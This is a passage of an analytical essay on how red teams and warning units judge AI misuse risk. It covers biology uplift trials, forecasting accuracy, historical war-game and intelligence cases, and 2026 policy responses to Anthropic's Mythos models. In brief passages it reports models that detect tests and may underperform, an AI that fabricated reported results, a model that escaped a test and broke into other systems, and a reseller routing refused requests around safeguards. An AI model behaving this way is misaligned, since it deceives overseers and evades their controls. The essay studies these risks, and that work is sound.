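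Anthropic had the safeguards ready in time because it had begun work on them early, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It also kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was safe enough.

The announcement gave no probability, so it cannot be scored as a warning. The decision it announced is easier to defend. Ho and Berg found that the tests did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could develop biological weapons with AI, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified because the tests did make the danger plausible.

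### Trials with novices

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, and they appear at first to contradict each other. The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), took place entirely on computers. It compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Of the 57 participants, 10 had no scientific background, and the other 47 had a technical background and could program. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

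The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices weren't making full use of them. Safeguards didn't hinder participants much, since 89.6% reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information.

The second study took place in a real laboratory, as had two small pilots before it. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no sign of uplift, although everyone, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well at the basic tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never done this kind of work. The five people with AI tended to do better than the five without, but the group was too small to show whether AI was the reason.

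Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger randomised trial for the non-profit Active Site. They assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models of mid-2025. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, had their safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked for eight weeks, without a teacher, on tasks that together resemble part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

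Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, compared with 55.3% of the control group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached the stage.

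So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

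Almost everybody had expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the main outcome before it was known: 30 superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting competitions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows each group's median forecast and the figures the trial's designers had used to decide how many participants they needed.

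| Source of estimate | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues don't consider the ranking of experts and superforecasters conclusive. Still, the result is a warning for offensive units, which usually rely on specialists to judge what a novice could do.

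### Why the AI didn't help more

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. The participants seemed to notice that they lacked it, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models will make little difference until they can teach it more effectively.

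Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one of the core tasks, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step that requires no manual skill.

The original study counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as making the right choice. Twelve of them completed the task, which suggested a 21% success rate for the practical work. But many of the 56 had asked for a mixture of right and wrong materials. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people actually used in their last attempt, only 29 had the right materials and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the original figure, so the practical work was easier than it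 had seemed.

If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose well may also be better with their hands. The finding still matters for the forecast, because the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but much weaker evidence about today's.

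Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that a lack of laboratory experience is poor protection. They distinguish routine skills, which people can learn in days or months, from expert judgement about unfamiliar failures, which takes years, and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills. Many students learn these skills, but usually from a teacher, and the novices in the trial had none. The trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence.

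### What experts thought AI would do to the risk

The largest survey of expert opinion predates these trials. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming AI had reached various levels of ability.

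The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median estimate was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to get around and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

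Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so most forecasts were off by at least five years. A unit with access to unreleased models would have had an advantage, since it could have run the test on them.

Although the condition for the 1.5% estimate has come true, the median estimate for a similar event was still 0.3% when Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters later in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys had different participants and the second also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. But it suggests that people had treated the test as a stand-in for practical ability and trusted it less once a model had passed it.

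They may have been right to do so, or they may have been finding reasons to dismiss each warning sign as it arrived, as Israeli analysts did in 1973. The surveys don't show which explanation is correct, because nobody had written down in advance what a high score would fail to prove.

The laboratory trial changed forecasters' estimates of the risk only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Experts had been badly wrong about when the virology result would come, so it would not be very surprising if success rates rose sooner than forecast.

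### Acting on a written test

People who favour acting early argue mainly that waiting for proof takes too long. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published it in February 2026. Four new frontier models were released while it was running, according to a METR article by one of the trial's authors. The trial had also taken four people more than a year to set up. Safeguards take months to build too, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will have neither the evidence nor the safeguards when it needs them.

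The size of the possible harm strengthens this argument. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a case in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000/0.0085). If there is a 5% chance that a new model has this effect, and safeguards would remove all of the added risk, waiting eight months for a trial before adding them would lead to 400 expected deaths (12,000 × 8/12 × 0.05).

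The Active Site trial can't exclude this case either. The confidence interval for its main outcome extends to 2.62 times the control group's success rate, which would be a success rate of about 17%, nearly 11 percentage points above the control group's. Tests can also understate the danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that a model that detects an uplift trial may perform below its ability.

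There are also strong reasons not to read too much into written tests. The same generation of models that made novices several times as accurate in computer studies produced no clear improvement in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift figures from written, computer and laboratory studies, because they measure different things. The laboratory trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or avoid the police. But Ho and Berg note that such a trial could also underestimate a real attacker, who might have years to practise and more determination than a paid volunteer.

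False alarms do harm here too. A classifier that blocks dangerous questions will also block some legitimate scientists, and it protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The estimate of 400 lives assumes they can't. If an equally capable model without safeguards were freely available, one company's precautions would save far fewer lives.

On balance, the early decision was sensible because its downsides were small compared with the possible harm and it was easy to reverse. A high score on a written test is a good reason to build safeguards and start a laboratory trial, but a poor basis for estimating the chance of an attack. Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers can't add safeguards after release. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check what the written tests mean. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but METR thinks skilled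 staff are scarcer than money.

Most of this evidence concerns novices, who may not be the most worrying group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that states and well-funded groups may gain relatively less from AI because they start with more skill, but that even a small improvement in their abilities could matter more. Trials with experts are harder to run, and their results are mixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes a developer's 2026 finding that no single plan was "both highly uplifted and likely to succeed".

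The nearest thing to evidence of real use came in September 2026, when Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that could have made a virus more dangerous. The request came through a reseller that served researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The reseller had arranged to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the reseller, but it returned within days.

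Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, since the same research can lead to vaccines. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic could see what the scientists had asked, but not what their institutes intended to do with the answers. Even the scientists may not know that, as Biopreparat's staff discovered. Governments may know more, but they may not be willing to share it.

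## How employers, secrecy and habits distort warnings

Every offensive unit has an employer who gains or loses from what the unit reports. Staff choose what to test, how long to keep trying and how to describe an unclear result, and a slight bias in each choice can produce a misleading warning even if nobody lies. An official who knows the direction of a unit's bias can correct for it, but only if the bias is fairly consistent.

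### Pressures in both directions

Several pressures push a unit to overstate a danger. If its budget depends on a threat, it has a reason to keep finding one. Its staff spend their time looking for ways in, so they learn more about how attacks succeed than about how attackers run out of money or patience. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers. A unit that misses an attack can also expect more blame than one that raises a false alarm. And when a company warns that its new model is dangerous, it also advertises the model's power.

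Other pressures lead a unit to understate risks. A planned release date limits how long it can test. Staff may give colleagues' work the benefit of the doubt, or worry about being the ones who delay a product. Tests may leave out the software tools that real attackers would add. Majumdar and colleagues also report that most testing is only in English, so it could miss a model that is easier to misuse in another language.

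Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that each week of work gives the team a 20% chance of finding it if it exists. A team that stops after two weeks would have had only a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of finding an existing capability, so if it finds nothing, there is still a 22% chance that the model is dangerous. If another team finds nothing after ten weeks, that chance is about 4%, but both teams could truthfully report that they had found nothing.

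A team that wants a striking result can keep trying until something works. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Reporting that success is fair if attackers can also afford 20 attempts, but readers need to know how many attempts the team made and how much each one cost.

Each pressure should leave traces that an outsider could look for:

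| Pressure | Likely error | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Overstatement | Warnings cluster before funding decisions, and the unit rarely withdraws one |
| Attacker's point of view | Overstatement | The unit demonstrates many attacks that no criminal copies |
| Blame for misses | Overstatement | False alarms rise after a missed attack |
| Publicity | Overstatement | The company reports its best runs without the number of attempts |
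| Release deadline | Understatement | Testing ends on the release date whether or not results are still improving |
| Loyalty to the employer | Understatement | The unit rates its employer's models as safer than outside testers do |
| Weak elicitation | Understatement | Users get much more out of the model within months of its release |
| Missing tools | Understatement | Attackers achieve more with the model than the unit did |

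A company team might exaggerate dangers that its employer sells protection against and play down those that would delay a release. If such errors cancel out, a unit's average record can look good while individual warnings are badly wrong. Anyone evaluating a unit should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of warning.

Predictions so far have both underestimated and overestimated AI capabilities. In cyber security, AISI first underestimated how fast models were improving and then overestimated how long its hardest test would last. In biology, specialists expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. These errors could all have been made in good faith. Models may also behave differently when tested, which can make results unreliable.

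### Team B, 1976

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was rapidly expanding its nuclear forces, and some of President Ford's outside advisers thought official intelligence estimates understated the threat. In August 1975 George Anderson, who chaired the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, proposed that outsiders study the same secret data and write a competing analysis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off. His successor, George Bush, agreed to the proposal in 1976, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

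Board members then helped choose the outsiders. Two of the three teams studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. This third team is the one people usually mean by Team B. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The CIA memo *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes still hoped to add Paul Nitze, who later appeared on the team's advisory panel.

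The team had at most twelve weeks, which it admitted was too little. It did not attempt a net assessment, although Andrew Marshall had briefed it. It concluded that official estimators had assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and so had missed that the Soviets were seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the Cold War, compared the team's claims with later evidence in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

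| Team B's view in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |
| The Soviet Union could secretly convert its SS-20 missiles to reach the United States | It converted none, and never deployed the SS-16, the long-range missile they would have become |
| The economy was unlikely to restrain Soviet nuclear forces | Soviet leaders had just slowed military spending and did not speed it up for nine years |
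| The Soviet Union might already have a new way to find submarines without using sound | No such threat appeared |

Garthoff found that whenever the team was wrong on an important specific point, it had overstated the threat. He had worked on arms control and clearly disliked the team's politics, but errors about facts such as the number of bombers can be checked without relying on his opinion.

The submarine claim shows how people with a fixed belief can explain away contrary evidence. The team knew of a large Soviet research effort but of no working system. It found this hard to understand, and suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed something that American intelligence had missed. But if finding a system would have been evidence of a threat, finding none was at least weak evidence against one. It may deserve little weight if the search was poor, but it can't count as evidence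 of danger. An AI unit would make the same mistake if it treated a high test score as proof of danger and a low one as proof that the model was hiding something.

Team B's supporters had a real grievance, because official estimates between 1963 and 1968 had put future numbers of Soviet long-range missiles too low. In comments attached to the Senate report, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that it made sense to choose panel members who disagreed with estimators who had been wrong. He wrote that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap.

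By 1976, however, the official estimates were beginning to err in the other direction. According to Garthoff, each year's main estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B was pushing estimators further towards an error they were already making. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces quoted in *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008), attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry, as Bracken does, and not to a plan for winning a war.

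The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence judged that the choice of Team B's members had predetermined the result. It thought much better of the two technical teams, which had a useful exchange with the official analysts, perhaps because they argued about narrower questions. It also criticised the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate prominent members of Team B. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right. In 1978 nobody could yet check most of the forecasts.

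The team was influential despite its errors. Its conclusions leaked to the press, and by 1978 Moynihan thought they had gone from heresy to respectability in Washington. Pipes, in *Team B*, later presented the episode as part of America's move away from relying on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still endorses the team's criticism of how American analysts think.

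### Millennium Challenge 2002

While Team B's sponsors chose who would argue the attackers' side, the sponsor of Millennium Challenge 2002 controlled the result by changing the rules. US Joint Forces Command ran this exercise in July and August 2002 with more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations, according to its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new way of fighting that the command had been developing.

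Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, led the opposing force, called Red, which played the military of a Persian Gulf country in a scenario set in 2007. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It notes that the command's own plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, a definition that did not include rejecting it.

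Van Riper knew that Blue, the American side, could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. Blue gave Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper saw Blue's ships gathering in the Gulf, concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Red fired cruise missiles from fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft, which overwhelmed the fleet's radar and sank 16 ships in a day, according to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*.

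The exercise's controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper's report says this figure was "re-engineered" to leave Blue with enough ships to continue. A fault in the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles fired from aircraft, which gave the controllers one good reason to question the original result. But when a retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship.

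Bringing the ships back was defensible. Resets are normal in war games, and Van Riper had expected one. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was better to keep experimenting for many more days than to leave the participants idle.

The controllers' next interventions did more damage. On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Real troops were due to carry out landings, and the simulated battle had to match them. Controllers told Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. They scripted a surrender on two of four disputed islands because Blue could not assemble enough force to take all four. They also refused Van Riper permission to use chemical weapons. When Blue could not find Red's commander, the controllers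 scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

Some rules had favoured Blue from the start. Red could not begin a significant attack at night, but a later version of the rule allowed Blue to do so. The first 50 missile-defence interceptors of one type were due in 2008, and even if they had arrived a year early, Blue would have had 67 fewer than it fired.

Van Riper had taken part in the exercise he was judging, and much of what he disliked had practical causes, such as too few staff and the schedule for the live troops. He rated several problems as minor. But the messages he reproduces from the controllers support his main complaint that after 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy that could win. The official report still called the exercise the command's "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts to date.

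Van Riper's criticism reached the press in 2002, but the evidence for it stayed secret. A researcher requested his report in 2013, and the Pentagon released it eleven years later, after reviews by five agencies and with some passages still censored, according to the National Security Archive's *"Rigged" War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Until then, outsiders had to decide whether to believe him or the exercise's organizers without seeing the report.

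An AI company could distort a test in similar ways without hiding anything from its own staff. It might stop a run when the model does something unexpected, rule out a tool as unrealistic, or repeat the test under conditions that are easier for the defender. Any of these may be reasonable, but they become a problem if the company reports only the final run.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Israel had a standing unit whose job was to prevent the kind of mistake it made in October 2023. Military intelligence set it up in 1974, on the advice of the inquiry into the previous year's surprise attack, to check and contradict other analysts' assessments. Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* gives its formal name as the Department of Control and its nickname as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true". By 2023 the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to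 The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*.

The prevailing view that September was that Israel had deterred Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, but the unit's head disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing a Channel 12 report, says he sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

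The warning was right. Hamas attacked on 7 October, 16 days after the first paper. But the public account is based on a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, when everyone knew what had happened, and on journalists' description of that letter. The papers would show how strongly he worded the warning.

Even as he later described it, the warning would have been hard to act on or score. "Soon" set no deadline, and "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, which Israel had faced many times. He doesn't seem to have given a probability or described a mass assault across the border. Dahl would have expected such a general warning to fail.

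His role may also have counted against him. Suppose commanders put the chance of an attack at 5%, and know that a unit ordered to disagree will object 90% of the time when an attack is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't. The unit's objection should raise their estimate only to about 7%. An analyst who seldom objects might do so 30% of the time before an attack and 2% of the time otherwise, and that analyst's objection should raise the estimate from 5% to 44%. Nobody has published how often the Israeli unit disagreed, so this example shows only why a commander might reasonably have discounted its objections.

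Sincere and much more specific warnings failed too. The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, who told senior officers shortly before the attack that Hamas's plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel said of the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare describes a report warning that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, close to the 251 it took. Junior intelligence staff say they alerted senior officers to the report, but the officers ignored them. The unit's formal role therefore can't be the main reason its warning failed.

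Officers also saw unusual activity in Gaza on the night before the attack. A military intelligence investigation quoted by Israel Hayom (2026) found that they interpreted it as an exercise or as preparation for an Israeli strike, much as analysts had explained away the Egyptian build-up in 1973. They tried to find out more but did not establish what was happening.

Aharon Haliva, who headed military intelligence at the time, has defended the decision not to react more strongly. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said that responding to every report would require "300,000 reservists on duty every day". This is a fair objection to mobilising the whole army after each warning. But commanders could have taken smaller steps, such as putting nearby units on higher alert, that would have been worthwhile even if an attack was unlikely.

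The Israeli military's study *Early Warning Revisited* blames senior commanders as well as intelligence officers for failing to notice that their ideas about Hamas were out of date. Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023 revived the question of who should provide strategic warning, which Israeli planners had considered since the 1960s, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025). Israel's devil's-advocate unit belonged to the intelligence service whose assessments it challenged. It could send its papers to anyone but could not make the service respond. Since the attack, dozens of intelligence reservists have complained that the military still silences dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

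### Companies, institutes and contractors

In its March 2025 article on its red team, Anthropic said the team's work "helps us move faster, not slower". On a favourable reading, this is what a good safety team should do. Anthropic had started work on its safeguards early, so they were ready when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A team that helps the company release products is also harder to close than one that only delays them.

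A critic could argue that if a team is valued for its speed, a finding that stops a release looks like a failure. Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. The article was also partly promotional, since it urged governments to work with AI companies and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

Both readings fit the sentence, so choosing between them requires other evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic applied costly safeguards without proof that it needed them, which counts against the critic. Its decision to hold back Mythos Preview is harder to interpret, because the company gave up sales but also drew enormous attention to the model. Epoch AI's review confirmed part of the warning, so publicity can't account for all of it. It would be more useful to know when the red team reported each result, what release dates were planned at the time and what,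 if anything, changed afterwards.

Company teams have another conflict of interest when they test competitors' models. Anthropic's warning about the Chinese model GLM-5.3 may well be accurate and important, but Anthropic sells access to its own models, so it benefits when customers and governments distrust free ones. A laboratory with no product to sell should check such findings.

Government institutes don't sell models, but they rely on developers to share unreleased ones voluntarily, so an institute that embarrasses a developer could lose access. Ministers who want investment from AI companies may also prefer reassuring results. But an institute that must justify its budget has a reason to find dangers. AISI has underestimated models, but it announced these errors itself, which is better evidence of honesty than a perfect record would be. Outsiders are much less able to judge an institute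 that tests in secret, as American agencies increasingly do.

Contractors that sell defences have the most obvious reason to exaggerate. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the large American government contractor Booz Allen, introduced a "Cyber Weapon Index" that ranks AI models as attackers. Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a realistic company network. Seventeen broke in without human help, but the report said only one could carry out a full attack from start to finish. It concluded that the United States "must move now" and called for faster AI-based defence, the kind of work Booz Allen does for the government.

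The conflict of interest doesn't make the findings wrong. Booz Allen scored models on what the network's logs recorded rather than on the models' own reports. This is a sound method, especially since some of the results the AI reported in the 2025 espionage campaign were made up. The firm also argued that testing models on their own understates the danger, because attackers combine them with other software. Anthropic's experiment with Carnegie Mellon supports this. When Booz Allen later tested newer models, it updated the rankings in an addendum and left the original report unchanged, so readers can compare the two.

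The presentation is less careful, because each model's index averages its score for finding software flaws and its score for carrying out an attack. The top model, Claude Mythos, scored 74 and 86 in the original report, for an index of 80. A model that scored 100 for finding flaws and 0 for attacking would tie with one that scored 50 for each, although defenders would need to prepare for them differently.

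The headline result is also confusing. Four models gained full control of the network, which Booz Allen describes as the last stage of an attack, yet it counted only one as completing an attack. This may be because the firm tested models both with and without login details. As evidence that AI has become an attacker, the report also cites an incident in which a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. This was a serious safety failure, but no one had chosen to misuse the model.

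### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Organisations often respond to a failure by appointing someone to disagree, an idea that fiction has encouraged. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the "tenth man" in the film *World War Z*, who must oppose any unanimous view, is a partly fictional version of the Israeli unit. But experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups produced better ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. These were small groups in a laboratory, and the Israeli sergeant's experience shows that sincere dissent can still go unheard. Still, a unit could easily ask its members what they personally believe, with a probability, and report this separately from the case they were told to argue.

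The Senate committee recommended outside panels with a broad range of views. Moynihan and Wallop preferred competing teams that each made the strongest case for one side. The Team B exercise suggests that a one-sided team needs an equally strong opponent and questions that evidence can answer, but one case can't show which approach is better.

Separate reporting lines have a mixed record. Keeping the FAA's red team apart from the local offices allowed it to find weaknesses they missed, but airport screening did not improve. Israel's unit could write directly to political leaders, but its warning still failed. Independence can't make anyone believe a result, but it can stop a manager from suppressing one or changing the rules halfway through a test, so it would probably have helped in Millennium Challenge.

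Outside replication has stronger support in AI. Outsiders estimated the faster rate of progress in hacking months before AISI adopted a similar figure. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the notebooks from the Active Site biology trial, which changed the likely explanation for its result. Replication works best when outsiders have the same model, tools and computing budget as the original team, but companies rarely provide all three. It also takes time, so it suits correcting a unit's methods better than checking an urgent warning.

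Good evidence from medicine supports registering forecasts before a test. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 57% of large American heart-disease trials published before 2000 found a benefit, compared with 8% of those published afterwards, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Other changes may have contributed, but one would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been choosing their best result after seeing the data.

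In AI research, Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts before a result was known, in this case the Active Site result, so nobody could claim afterwards to have expected it. If AISI had also recorded how long it expected Zero Energy to last, with a probability, outsiders could measure the error and correct its next estimate. Even a unit that works in secret could publish a forecast of a test score, because it does not reveal how to carry out an attack.

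## From warning to action: thresholds, orders and the Mythos case

As the example of mobilising an army showed, a warning can justify action even if it is probably wrong. The general test is the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of a protective measure with the loss it is likely to prevent. Acting is worthwhile when:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of the attack, L is the loss it would cause, e is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure.

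Suppose a measure costs $200 million and would prevent 60% of a $10 billion loss from an attack. It would save $6 billion if the attack came, so a government should take it if the chance of an attack is above about 3.3% (200/6,000). British analysts would call a 4% risk a "remote chance", and an official who read only those words might wrongly decide to do nothing.

Officials can also use the rule to estimate what a unit is worth. Suppose they faced 1,000 possible attacks like this one, each with a 1% chance of happening. A unit that warned of 60% of the real attacks and 10% of the others would give 6 correct warnings and 99 false alarms. Acting on all 105 would cost $21 billion and save $36 billion. Without the unit, officials could either do nothing or spend $200 billion protecting against all 1,000 attacks to save $60 billion.

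The share of the loss that a measure removes is often the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what attackers could do anyway. If they can switch to another model that is nearly as good, withdrawing one model might remove only 10% of the loss, and the chance of an attack would have to be above 20% to justify the same $200 million. If withdrawal removed only 1% of the loss, it would not be worthwhile even if the attack were certain. A unit therefore needs to report both what the model can do and its uplift over other tools.

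The answer also depends on who pays. If a company pays the whole $200 million but would bear only 5% of the loss from an attack ($300 million), it gains from acting only when the chance of an attack is above 67% (200/300). This is the main economic argument for not leaving the decision entirely to developers.

A short delay can be better than either acting at once or doing nothing. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of leading to the $10 billion attack. Taking the $200 million measure immediately has an expected net benefit of $100 million. If holding the model back for a month costs $20 million, and tests during that month show for certain whether the measure is needed, the expected net benefit rises to $270 million (0.05 × 5,800 − 20). Real tests are less conclusive, but the example shows why it is attractive to test before release, when a delay doesn't take the model away from its users.

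### The Mythos case, April to July 2026

The clearest recent example of tests leading to action began in April 2026, when Anthropic held back its model Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. The company also started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

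The White House had previously shown little interest in safety reviews. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that its Office of the National Cyber Director met with industry twice in the week before 4 May to discuss Mythos Preview and similar models. The office was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. In a letter on 13 May, the Office of Representative Latta (2026) warned that AI could soon find software flaws faster than the existing system could handle them. It asked the National Cyber Director's office to plan for large numbers of disclosures and to give trusted defenders more access to the models.

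By then officials were drafting an executive order. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) describes plans under which developers would voluntarily share models before release and the NSA might run classified tests on them. The draft provided for a 90-day review. On 21 May President Trump postponed the order. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes his decision to concerns that the order could make the United States less competitive.

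Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Under one clause, quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

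A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive under export-control law that barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

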